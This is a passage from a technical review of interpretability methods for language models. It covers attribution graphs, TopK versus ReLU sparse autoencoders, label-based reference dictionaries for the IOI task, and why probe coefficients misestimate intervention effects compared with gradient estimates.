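Ameisen and colleagues keep the errors as separate nodes. They extend the approach to an 18-layer model and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This produces an attribution graph for each prompt. The strength of the link from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times a weight that sums all the linear paths between them. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applies the same technique to GPT-2 small.

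With the error nodes included, the graph reproduces the model's output on its prompt exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this is because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoders miss. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the model computes the answer the way the graph shows. Without the error nodes, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original model on 50% of test prompts, after Ameisen and colleagues had excluded the easiest ones.

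A better test is whether the graph predicts the effects of interventions on the original model. In Ameisen and colleagues' experiments, the graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablation. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

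Cross-layer features can also hide steps. On a prompt about capitals, ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it may leave out intermediate steps that the original model uses.

Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from MLP neurons instead of transcoder features and measured how much of the influence on the output they could trace through units rather than errors. With 10 to 100 active units, Google's public Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not.

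### Features that enter and leave

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, argues that graphs built with TopK dictionaries miss most of an intervention's effect on even the next layer's features, because they assume that the same features stay active.

Suppose an SAE keeps the two largest values and sets the rest to 0, and three features have values of 5, 3 and 2.9. If an ablation in the previous layer lowers the second value to 2.8, the second feature drops out of the top two and falls from 3 to 0, while the third rises from 0 to 2.9. The graph predicts that the second feature will fall by only 0.2.

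Li zeroed one feature at a time in five public pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. This changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that became active or inactive accounted for 73 to 84% of the total squared change in activations.

Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's value and then reapplies the TopK rule. The error below is the length of the difference between the predicted and true changes, divided by the length of the true change, so predicting no change gives an error of 1.

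| SAEs | Median error, standard graph | Median error, margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 3 to 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK, Pythia-160M, layers 6 to 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), layers 3 to 4 | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The margin graph is less useful than it appears from these figures. Rerunning the model gives the exact answer and was faster, taking 2.93 milliseconds for 48 interventions on an A100 GPU, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph. When Li ablated all 16 active features at once on the Pythia-70M pair, the margin graph was slightly worse than the standard one.

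The margin graph also predicted the model's behaviour less well than the standard graph. Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into Pythia-70M and compared the resulting change in logit difference on subject-verb agreement with the true change. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.146 for the standard graph, 0.285 for the margin graph, and 0.237 for predicting no change. Swapping one feature for another looks like a large change in the dictionary, but a change in the error term cancels much of it, and the test held the error term fixed. The standard graph was therefore better for estimating a contribution to a task, at least on this task and pair of layers.

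The cut-off also makes graphs from different training runs hard to compare. Li trained several TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from different random starts and rewrote the features of one as combinations of another's. This reproduced 85% of a graph when all of the second SAE's features were available, but only 47% when Li used only the active ones. Most of the drop came from features just below the cut-off.

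Kissane, Dunefsky, Ge and their colleagues used ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 small. A ReLU feature's activation rises continuously from zero instead of jumping, and in Li's ReLU pair, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the squared change. This problem should therefore affect the GPT-2 small circuits much less, although Li didn't test that model.

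## Judging learned features against features built from labels

Ablation scores and attribution graphs describe the features that an SAE learned. Nobody has a list of the features that GPT-2 small really uses, so the SAE's features can't be checked against it directly. Makelov and colleagues therefore built a reference dictionary for IOI from labels, using what was already known about the circuit, and tested how close SAE features come to it.

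### A reference dictionary from three labels

Each prompt has three labels: the name of the indirect object (IO), the name of the subject (S), and the order of the two names (ABB or BAB). Every value of a label gets one feature vector at each place in the circuit. For the indirect object, the vector is

$$u_{\text{IO}=x} = \mathbb{E}\big[a(p) \mid \text{IO}(p) = x\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[a(p)\big]$$

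where $a(p)$ is the activation on prompt $p$. The vector for "Mary" is thus the average activation over prompts whose indirect object is "Mary", minus the average over all IOI prompts. The vectors for subjects and orders follow the same rule. The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus three vectors:

$$\hat{a}(p) = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

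Three features are active on every prompt, each always at the same strength. An SAE is more flexible, but the restriction matters little here because a name is either "Mary" or not.

To edit an activation, one subtracts the vector for the old value and adds the vector for the new one. Take the prompt "When John and Alice went to the store, Alice gave a book to", where the answer is "John", and suppose a name mover's output has two dimensions:

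1. The output averages (1, 1) over all prompts, (3, 1) over prompts with "John" as the indirect object, and (1, 4) over those with "Mary".
2. The vector for "John" is therefore (2, 0), and the vector for "Mary" is (0, 3).
3. If the output on this prompt is (3.2, 0.7), the edited output is (3.2, 0.7) − (2, 0) + (0, 3) = (1.2, 3.7).

The edit leaves in place the subject, the order and anything that the labels don't explain.

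Makelov and colleagues computed these vectors from 20,000 prompts, for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Simple averages work because the three labels vary independently. If "Mary" appeared mostly in ABB prompts, its vector would include part of the order signal. Makelov and colleagues recommend least-squares regression when labels are correlated in this way.

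The choice of labels affects the quality of the reconstructions. Labelling the first, second and third name in the sentence gave poor reconstructions. Labelling each name together with its position gave almost the same reconstructions as using the three separate labels, so these results don't identify a single correct set of labels.

### Whether the reconstructions carry the task

The first test is whether a dictionary's reconstructions are sufficient and necessary for the task. Makelov and colleagues intervened on groups of heads with the same role, such as all the S-inhibition heads, because this has a stronger effect than changing one head.

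For sufficiency, they replaced the activations with their reconstructions and divided the resulting logit difference by the normal one, which was about 3.3 on their prompts. For necessity, they removed the reconstruction and kept only the average activation plus the error term. If the error term contains nothing useful for the task, this should do as much damage as replacing the activation with its average alone. The score is

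$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|\text{LD}_{\text{mean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{mean + error}}|}{|\text{LD}_{\text{mean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{normal}}|}$$

For example, if the logit difference is normally 3.3, falls to 0.3 with the average alone, and is 0.9 with the average plus the error term, necessity is $1 - 0.6/3 = 0.8$. A reconstruction can be sufficient but score low on necessity if the error term holds a second copy of the same information.

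The reference dictionary did well on both scores. ReLU SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on IOI prompts also did well, although they had described these SAEs as significantly worse than the reference in their May 2024 preprint. ReLU SAEs trained on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages, did notably worse.

### Changing a few features

The second test measures whether editing a few features has the same effect as changing the prompt. For comparison, the researchers run the model with the true activation patched in from the counterfactual prompt, such as the one with "Mary" in place of "John". Edit accuracy is the share of edits that give the same top next token as this run.

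The measure uses agreement with the true patch because a correct edit doesn't always produce a new name. For instance, reversing the order signal in the S-inhibition heads should disrupt the model's choice between the names. But agreement is easy to reach when the true patch has no effect. For edits to the subject's name, the unedited model already agreed with the true patch most of the time, so those edits are a weak test of any dictionary.

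An SAE has no feature labelled "IO is John", so the researchers had to choose which features to change. In one version of the test, they looked for a small set that brings the original activation $a_s$ as close as possible to the counterfactual activation $a_t$:

$$\min_{|R \cup A| \le k} \Big\lVert a_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i d_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i d_i - a_t \Big\rVert$$

$R$ is the set of features to remove, $A$ is the set to add, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the feature activations on the original and counterfactual prompts. With $k = 2$, the edit can remove one feature and add another, as a reference edit does. A greedy search picks the features separately for each pair of prompts, without considering what the features mean. In a stricter version, the researchers picked the features whose firing best matched the old and new label values.

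#### How much of the activation an edit replaces

An edit could succeed simply by overwriting everything. There are about 93,000 combinations of IO, S and order in these prompts. An SAE with one feature for each combination would pass the test by swapping a single feature, yet it would not separate the name from the order at all. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured the weight of the features that an edit removes:

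$$\text{weight}(i) = \frac{(f_i d_i) \cdot (\hat{a} - b)}{\lVert \hat{a} - b \rVert^2}$$

The weights of all active features sum to 1. If two features add (3, 0) and (0, 1) to a reconstruction, then $\hat{a} - b$ is (3, 1), its squared length is 10, and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. An edit that removes the first feature therefore replaces 90% of the reconstruction by this measure. In the SAE with one feature per combination, every edit would remove a weight of 1. The standard for a good edit is the weight that the matching reference edit removes.

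The weight describes only the geometry of one activation, so it isn't the feature's contribution to the task.

#### Results by type of SAE and training data

This work's conclusion changed between versions. In the preprint, Makelov and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs trained on IOI prompts could edit the order and, to a small extent, the IO name, but needed more features than the reference and still fell short of it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, Makelov (2024) then tried newer types of SAE and a rule that takes little compute to select the ones that edit well. Some of these came close to the reference. The version published at ICLR 2025 includes Gated and TopK SAEs and reaches a more favourable conclusion than the preprint.

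| Dictionary | Training data | Result of editing |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | IOI prompts with labels | One swap agrees with the true patch over 80% of the time, for IO and order |
| ReLU SAE | IOI prompts | Markedly worse than the reference |
| Gated SAE | IOI prompts | Competitive with the reference when swapping one feature for another |
| TopK SAE, 3 active features | IOI prompts | Competitive, and the closest to the reference overall |
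| ReLU SAE | OpenWebText | Often needs 32 or more changed features, which may replace nearly the whole reconstruction |
| ReLU SAE with random, fixed directions | IOI prompts | About as poor as the SAE trained on OpenWebText |

ReLU SAEs still did worse in the published comparison, so the type of SAE seems to account for at least part of the improvement. Shrinkage may be one reason, since subtracting a feature that fires too weakly removes only part of its signal. The TopK SAEs also had an advantage that SAEs normally lack, because the researchers set the number of active features to three, the number of labels.

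The favourable result applies only to SAEs trained on the task itself. Makelov and colleagues didn't train Gated or TopK SAEs on OpenWebText, so the poor result for general text could come from the data, the type of SAE or both. They also tried TopK SAEs trained on general data in a small language model trained on children's stories. The prompts name an animal and a sport that a child loves and end in "really loved both". Changing two to eight features didn't reproduce the full effect of the reference edits.

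Most of the circuit experiments on GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M use dictionaries trained on general text, so this weakness could affect them too. But Makelov and colleagues' OpenWebText SAEs each covered a single head and had 8,192 features, of which between 20% and 90% were dead. Kissane and colleagues' SAEs covered whole attention layers with three to six times as many features, and may represent the task better.

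High edit accuracy doesn't give an individual feature a stable score, because the greedy search may remove one "John" feature on one prompt and a different one on the next. The stricter version, which always selects the features that best match the label, comes closer to testing individual features, and SAEs generally did worse on it.

### Descriptions and causal roles

The third test asks whether a feature's description fits what the feature does in the model. Makelov and colleagues first scored how well a description such as "the indirect object is Mary" predicts when the feature fires. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fit the description, and recall is the share of fitting prompts on which it fires. The F1 score combines them:

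$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a feature fires on 50 prompts, 40 of which are among the 60 "Mary" prompts, its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 score is 0.73. The F1 score ignores how strongly the feature fires, so a feature that fires strongly on the "Mary" prompts and weakly on all the others would score badly, even though its strength clearly indicates the name.

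The possible descriptions included single names, names in a given position, and groups of names. Many features scored above 0.8. In the output of one name mover, one feature scored 0.95 for "Ashley" and another scored 0.86 for a group of 23 names, most of them beginning with "E" or "A". A similar feature for names with "E" also fired on web text just before words that begin with "E" and raised the logits of such words, so its role is broader than IOI prompts alone would show.

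A high F1 score means only that the feature and the label occur together. To test the features' causal role, Makelov and colleagues patched the well-described features in the name movers' outputs with their values from a counterfactual prompt and left the others alone. They also patched the other features and left the well-described ones alone. With an F1 cut-off of 0.6, the well-described features largely determined which name the model predicted.

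With stricter cut-offs, the two interventions gave different results. Patching only the features above 0.8 was much less effective at producing the new name. Yet when the researchers held those features at their original values and patched everything else, the model kept predicting the old name. A set of features can therefore be enough to preserve an answer without being enough to change it, so its estimated importance depends on which of the two a researcher tests.

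### Occlusion and over-splitting

Comparing SAEs with the reference also revealed two ways a dictionary can misrepresent a signal the model uses. Both appeared in the queries of the name mover head in layer 10, which determine where it attends.

#### Occlusion

These queries contain both the IO name and the subject's name. Removing either one with the reference vectors changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so both matter. But SAEs trained on these queries learned features for most IO names but few subject names. Makelov and colleagues varied the dictionary size, sparsity penalty and training length, and used up to 100,000 prompts. At the best settings, 85% of names had an IO feature with an F1 score of at least 0.5. No setting produced a subject feature that met this threshold for more than 22 of the 216 names.

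They call this occlusion, and they suspect it happens because the reference vectors for IO names are slightly longer than those for subjects, so reconstructing the IO vectors reduces the squared error more. The more of the IO vectors they subtracted from the activations before training, the more subject features the SAEs found. A toy model with random vectors of matching lengths showed the same pattern, though the pattern faded when they accepted features with lower F1 scores.

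Occlusion can make an important signal look irrelevant. If no feature represents "the subject is John", a ranking of features can't show what that signal contributes. Its effect of about 0.5 remains in the error term or spreads across features that mostly represent something else.

#### Over-splitting

The order of the names has only two values, so two features should be enough to represent it. The SAEs instead split it across ten or more features. Each feature fired on a small set of prompts with the same name order. These sets barely overlapped and had no clear meaning.

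SAEs trained from other random starts or on other prompts found order features that were more alike than chance would predict, so chance alone doesn't explain the splitting. Makelov and colleagues also reproduced the splitting in a toy model with activations in two overlapping clusters. An SAE with 1,000 suitably scaled random directions had a lower training loss than the best SAE with one feature per cluster, even with unlimited data. Splitting a simple signal can therefore lower the training loss. They add that splitting isn't necessarily a failure, since the model itself may not treat the order as one simple two-way signal.

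Over-splitting lowers the average contribution of each feature. Suppose the ABB signal adds 2 to the logit difference, half of the prompts are ABB, and ten features each cover a tenth of those. Each feature fires on 5% of all prompts, so removing it lowers the average logit difference by only $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$. That is below the 0.2 by which Kissane and colleagues picked out their three features, although each feature has an effect of 2 wherever it fires. Reporting how often a feature fires and its effect on those prompts would reveal this. Ablating the ten features together would measure the signal's full effect.

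### Limits of the labels and the prompts

A dictionary could describe the model well and still do badly on these tests because it divides up the information differently. Makelov and colleagues describe a dictionary that represents a name as a large vector for its usual gender plus a small correction for the name itself. Changing a name might then take two swaps, and neither feature would necessarily resemble the reference vector. In their second example, each feature covers several names, and a particular name is the sum of the features that include it. Makelov and colleagues think the SAEs they trained on IOI activations most resemble the second example.

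The test for sufficiency and necessity avoids this problem because it doesn't use the labels to judge an SAE. The editing test depends on them more heavily, because they determine which counterfactual prompts to use. Wang and colleagues' circuit independently supports the labels, and the reference dictionary built from them passes the same tests. These results suggest that the dictionary is one good description of the model's activations, but they don't prove that it lists the model's actual features.

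The prompts also come from only three templates, two for training and one for testing, and the main results cover a single model. A smaller test on GPT-2 small used a year-completion task that Dunefsky and colleagues also studied. Swapping as few as two features of ReLU SAEs trained on that task matched the true patch on 90% of prompts, compared with 38% for no intervention. That task also has a fixed template and an obvious label. Researchers would have to find suitable labels for every new task before building a reference, and such labels are much harder to find for open-ended text.

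### Features that researchers know in advance

With synthetic data, researchers choose the true features themselves, so they don't have to guess the right labels. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. The SAEs had the right number of features and the right target for how many should be active. Three newer types of SAE, including JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one setting. A fairly good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, at least in data this crowded.

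Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested by intervention whether features that point in the right direction also behave correctly. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 known features into eight dimensions and recover them. The network kept 22 features and dropped the 10 least important. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the compressed activations and paired each true feature with the SAE feature closest in direction. A pair counted as a match if its cosine similarity, ignoring sign, was at least 0.90.

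For the ablation test, Bal presented one true feature alone, set its matched SAE feature to zero, and measured how far the network's output for the true feature fell. Specificity is this fall divided by the average change in the other outputs. For the steering test, Bal turned the true feature off, forced the SAE feature on, and measured the rise in the same way.

| | Good SAE (4 active features) | Degraded SAE (13 active features) |
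|---|---|---|
| True features with a match | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matched SAE features that never fire for the true feature | 2 | 3 |
| Median specificity of ablation | 134 | 68 |
| Median specificity of steering | 38 | 17 |

Most matches therefore had strong and specific effects, but a few had no effect under ablation because they never fired. Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure for the degraded SAE, up to 77%, which comes from an earlier run where 17 of the 22 closest SAE features never fired. Bal counts only one of those 17 as similar enough to be a match, so 77% is not the failure rate among matched features.

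All five failures in the table have the same cause. The toy network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one feature for each pair. For example, SAE feature 78 fires whenever true feature 1 is present and never when true feature 8 is present, because its activation can't be negative. Its similarity to feature 8 is −0.9997, which counts as a match only if the sign is ignored. Keeping the sign would have ruled out all five matches, so they reflect how matches were counted more than the quality of the SAEs.

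Steering still worked for these pairs. Forcing feature 78 to a negative value raised the output for true feature 8 with a specificity of 310, even though ablating it had no effect. But the SAE never produces a negative value, so the feature doesn't contribute this way when the network runs normally. Bal's figures come from a single training run, and the exact counts changed between runs.

A score based on firing would catch such cases without any intervention. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a synthetic test that scores SAEs against 16,384 known features in two ways. One score pairs SAE features with true features one to one and averages how similar their directions are. The other uses the F1 score to check whether each SAE feature fires when its true feature is present.

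Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 small, using Bloom's SAE for layer 8. The true features of GPT-2 aren't available, so Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts and estimated each concept's direction from the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Only seven concepts had a matching SAE feature, even after Bal lowered the matching threshold to 0.5, and one of the seven features never fired for its concept. The median specificity of ablation was 1.6, barely above 1, the value at which ablation changes the target no more than the other outputs.

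One SAE feature was also the closest to eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It may represent something that the prompts for those concepts share, or the estimated directions may be poor. With seven matches and only approximate directions, the test is not enough to estimate how often features in real dictionaries fail this way.

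## Features that predict the outcome and features that change it

The least compute-intensive way to look for the features behind a behaviour is to run the model on many prompts and check which features activate differently when it succeeds and when it fails. This covers every feature in the dictionary at once and needs no interventions. But a feature can predict the outcome without affecting it, for instance because both depend on the same word in the prompt.

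### The "keys" feature in GPT-2 small

Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for features that signal failure on their 300 IOI prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 239 right and 61 wrong. They used Bloom's SAE for layer 8 and averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens of a prompt. They then compared the two groups of prompts using Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar f_{\text{wrong}} - \bar f_{\text{right}}}{s}$$

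The numerator is the difference between the feature's average activations in the two groups. The pooled standard deviation $s$ measures how much the activation varies within the groups. A $d$ of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart. A $d$ above 0.8 in either direction conventionally counts as a large effect, and 105 of the 24,576 features exceeded that threshold.

Feature 17,491 had the highest $d$, 2.93. Its average activation was 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes, which implies a pooled standard deviation of about 3.4. Because $d$ divides the difference in means by this standard deviation, a feature that fires weakly can score almost as high. Feature 7,536 averaged only 0.76 on the failures and 0.01 on the successes, yet its $d$ was 2.90.

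Neuronpedia's automatic description of feature 17,491 is about encryption and security keys. One of the eight objects used in the prompts is "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%) but on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The feature fired on 42 failures and 3 successes, the same numbers as for the keys prompts, so it seems to detect the word whether or not the model answers correctly.

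This suggested that the word "keys" activates a cryptography feature that interferes with the task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this explanation with three controls.

They first set the feature to zero at every token of the 45 keys prompts. If the explanation were right, accuracy should have risen towards the 92.5% that the model achieved with other objects. Instead it fell from three right answers (6.7%) to two (4.4%). The researchers point out that several features may cause the failures together, or that the damage may happen before layer 8. The feature could also contribute too little to flip an answer, and measuring the logit difference would have shown this.

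Some of these failures may also have little to do with confusing the two names, since the model may continue "gave the keys to" with a word such as "the", which the scoring rule counts as wrong.

For the next control, they trained classifiers to predict failure from the activations and scored each by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random failure above a random success (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.929 with the raw 768-dimensional activation, 0.927 with the top 100 SAE features, and 0.839 with feature 17,491 alone. A rule that predicts failure whenever the object is "the keys" would score 0.838 on these prompts, so the feature's strength adds almost nothing beyond knowing the object. This control tests prediction, so it isn't evidence for or against a causal role.

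Finally, they repeated the audit on five sets of prompts generated from different random seeds. The failure rate on keys prompts stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one of the five runs. Feature 7,536 ranked first in two, and features 10,960 and 19,149 in one each. Those last three were all among the top five in the original run, with $d$ between 2.78 and 2.90, so a small change in the prompts was enough to reorder them. Ranking first is weak evidence that a feature is special when the scores are this close. They used the same SAE in all five runs, so this control doesn't show how the ranking would vary between SAEs.

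Without the keys prompts, the number of features that passed the significance test fell from 146 to 5, and the largest $d$ fell to about 1.40. The test also had less power, because only 19 failures were left. Most of the features that had seemed to predict IOI failure were therefore tracking the word "keys".

### Why recorded activations and outputs aren't enough

Guo and colleagues mathematically analyse a more general form of the audit's problem, asking whether activations and outputs recorded on ordinary prompts can ever determine what an intervention will do.

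Suppose an activation $H$ has two coordinates that are equal on every prompt, so $H = (X, X)$, and the output is $F(x) = x_2$. The later layers use only the second coordinate, but the first predicts the output perfectly. Someone who records only activations and outputs can't distinguish this model from any other of the form

$$F_t(x) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

because $x_1 - x_2$ is zero on every prompt. Yet these models respond differently when a researcher raises $x_1$ by 1 and leaves $x_2$ alone:

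| Model | Output on a prompt where $X = 2$ | Effect of raising $x_1$ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $t = 0$, so $F = x_2$ | 2 | 0 |
| $t = 1$, so $F = x_1$ | 2 | 1 |
| $t = -5$ | 2 | −5 |

If two SAE features both fire whenever "keys" appears, but only one of them affects the later layers, the two will have the same correlation with failure even though ablating only one of them changes the output. Telling them apart by correlation would require prompts on which only one of the two fires, not more prompts of the same kind.

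The general result concerns the first-order effect of an edit $\Delta$, averaged over prompts:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\big]$$

This is the attribution patching estimate, where the edit could be a zero ablation, for example. Let $V$ be the space of directions in which activations differ between prompts, and let $x_1$ now be the activation on one of the prompts. If a vector $\zeta$ is perpendicular to $V$, adding $\zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$ to $F$ leaves every recorded output unchanged but changes $\alpha$ by $\zeta \cdot \bar{u}$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average edit. Unless $\bar{u}$ lies within $V$, a suitable $\zeta$ can give $\alpha$ any value, positive or negative. In the example, $V$ is spanned by $(1, 1)$, $\zeta$ is $t\,(1, -1)$ and the edit is $(1, 0)$, so the change is $t$.

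The result applies to every score that depends only on activations and outputs, including correlations, differences between group averages and regression coefficients. It assumes that nothing rules out the altered functions, so knowing how the model computes its output could narrow the possibilities. It also does not apply if natural activations vary in every direction.

The condition held almost completely in Guo and colleagues' experiments. They grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and no group in the test data had more than eleven prompts. Activations within a group can therefore differ in at most ten directions, while GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions at every token. For the median feature in that model, 99.94% of the length of a steering edit (adding a multiple of the feature's direction) lay outside those directions. The small groups account for much of this, and the researchers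 caution that activations could vary in more directions across a larger population of prompts. The problem is also easy to avoid with an open model, by computing the gradient or running the intervention.

### Three errors in a probe's prediction

A correlation doesn't directly predict the size of an intervention's effect, but a linear regression does. Guo and colleagues fit a probe that predicts the output from the dot product of the final token's activation with a feature's direction. If the coefficient is $\beta$ and an edit changes this dot product by 2 on average, the probe predicts that the output will change by $2\beta$. They prove that the difference between the probe's prediction $\rho$ and the gradient estimate $\alpha$ always splits into three terms:

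$$\rho - \alpha = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit-gradient covariance}$$

Each term has a small example in which it is the only one that isn't zero.

| Term | Activation and output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | $x$ is −1 or 1, output $x^3$ | raise $x$ by 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | $H = (X, X)$, output $x_2$ | raise $x_1$ by 1 | 1 | 0 |
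| Edit-gradient covariance | $x$ is 0 or 2, output $x^2/4$ | set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The Stein residual arises when the output is a curved function of the activation. The probe fits one straight line across the prompts, while the gradient is the slope of the curve at each prompt. For example, if the output is $x^3$ and the two prompts have activations of −1 and 1, the probe's line has a slope of 1, but the gradient is $3x^2 = 3$ at both prompts.

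The omitted-variable term arises when something correlated with the feature affects the output. The probe's estimate for $x_1$ then includes the effect of $x_2$, even though the edit doesn't change $x_2$. The term also includes the effects of edits at tokens that the probe doesn't use. For example, if an IOI feature fires only at S2, ablating it doesn't change its score at the final "to", so a probe on that token predicts no effect, however much the feature contributes.

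The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation because zeroing a feature makes a larger edit where the feature fires more strongly. In the example, the average edit is −1 and the average slope is 0.5, and their product is the probe's −0.5. But the edit is −2 where the slope is 1 and 0 where the slope is 0, so the average of the products is −1. For steering, the covariance is zero because the edit is the same on every prompt.

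The theorem gives the gap between the probe's prediction and the gradient estimate, but the gradient estimate can differ from the true effect. In the covariance example, setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and changes nothing on the rest. The true average effect is −0.5, which matches the probe's prediction, while the gradient estimate is twice as large. Only real interventions can show which prediction is more accurate in a language model.

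### Predictions and measured effects in four models

Guo and colleagues ran such interventions on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one public SAE for each model. For GPT-2 small, they used Bloom's layer 6 SAE. Their eleven tasks included IOI, antonyms, arithmetic, and facts such as capitals and birthplaces. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to test them.

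The score for a task is the log-probability of the right answer, measured in standard deviations for that task. The probes were fitted within groups of prompts that share an answer and a length, because a probe fitted to a whole task mostly picks up differences in answer and length.

They chose candidate features using FDFI, a statistical importance score that accounts for correlations between features. The score depends only on activations and outputs, so the theorem applies to it. The table gives all the main results for GPT-2 small and the range across the other three models.

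| Measure | GPT-2 small | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a task and a feature chosen by FDFI | 46 | 23 to 457 |
| Gradient estimate as a share of the probe coefficient, median | 4.6% (95% interval 3.0 to 5.9%) | 2.8 to 3.2% |
| Pairs where this share is below 10% | 73.9% | 75.1 to 82.6% |
| Stein residual relative to the coefficient, median | 0.614 | 0.583 to 0.922 |
| Omitted-variable term relative to the coefficient, median | 0.514 | 0.406 to 0.593 |
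| Ablations where the probe predicts almost nothing but the gradient estimate isn't negligible | 37.0% | 4.3 to 29.6% |
| Effect of a small steering step relative to the gradient estimate, median | 1.000 | 1.000 to 1.001 |
| Effect of a small steering step relative to the probe coefficient, median | 0.0076 | 0.0025 to 0.0037 |
| Reduction in average error on ablations from using the gradient instead of the probe | 0.303 | 0.114 to 0.300 |
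| Correct sign on ablations, gradient | 92% | 91 to 97% |
| Correct sign on ablations, probe | 21% | 17 to 35% |
| Tasks where the feature with the largest steering effect ranks first, by FDFI / coefficient / gradient | 1 / 0 / 4 of 6 | 2 / 1 / 12 of 22 |
| Extra effect of ablating a set chosen by gradient instead of by coefficient | 0.454 | 0.309 to 2.137 |
| Extra effect of ablating a set chosen by gradient instead of by FDFI | 0.290 | −0.209 to 1.380 |

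The near-perfect match for small steering steps is to be expected, because the steps typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%, and almost any smooth function follows its gradient over such a short distance. The rows do show that the probe's coefficient is a poor estimate of the effect. In GPT-2 small, it was about 130 times the true effect.

Regression coefficients estimated from small groups of prompts are noisy, and noise alone could make them look too large compared with the gradient. In a simulation where the coefficient and the gradient estimate differed only by noise, the median ratio of gradient to coefficient for GPT-2 small was 22.6%. The observed ratio of 4.6% is far lower, so noise alone doesn't explain the gap.

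Ablation is the harder test for the gradient because it removes a feature's whole activation. In GPT-2 small, the gradient's average error was 0.026 standard deviations, compared with 0.329 for the probe, and its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the true effects. In the two Gemma models the correlation was only about 0.6, so the gradient usually predicted the sign of the effect correctly but predicted its size much less accurately.

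The probe's sign agreement is 17 to 35%, below the 50% expected by chance. Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever a feature doesn't fire at the final token, so the low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the probe tends to predict the wrong direction. Of the 46 pairs in GPT-2 small, the probe predicted almost no change for 17 with a non-negligible gradient estimate, and in 15 of those pairs the feature never fired at the final token. The signs were opposite for 11 pairs and the same for 13, and the gradient estimate was negligible for the remaining 5.

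Probes that average over all token positions avoid most of this limitation, but they still predicted effects several times larger than the gradient did.

#### An example with two features

One of Guo and colleagues' examples shows the difference. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI ranks feature 102,779 first among the 39 features it selects for the task, and feature 99,439 only 23rd. Ablating the top feature raises the probability to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raises it to 0.403, even though that edit is only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, by a rule that required the gradient to do better than FDFI, so it doesn't show how common the difference is.

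#### Where the gradient breaks down

The gradient's advantage shrinks as steering edits grow. Guo and colleagues set the size of each edit as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation on the test prompts. When edits equaled the maximum, the average steering effect differed from the gradient estimate by more than half the estimate's size for 4 to 24% of the pairs FDFI selected. At five times the maximum, it differed by that much for 65 to 74% of them.

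Gradient rankings also became less accurate as the steps grew. With steps of one standard deviation of the feature's score, the top-ranked feature had the largest effect in all 28 combinations of model and task. This fell to 16 with steps of one maximum activation and to 5 with steps of five times the maximum, where random choice would succeed in about 3. A gradient ranking is therefore of little use for steering experiments that push a feature far beyond its normal range.

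#### Sets of features and the Gemma-2-2B exception

For the last two rows of the table, the researchers chose sets of up to ten features and ablated each set on prompts they hadn't used for gradient selection. In all 28 combinations, the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe coefficient. In GPT-2 small, the average effect was 0.467 standard deviations for sets chosen by gradient and 0.013 for those chosen by probe coefficient.

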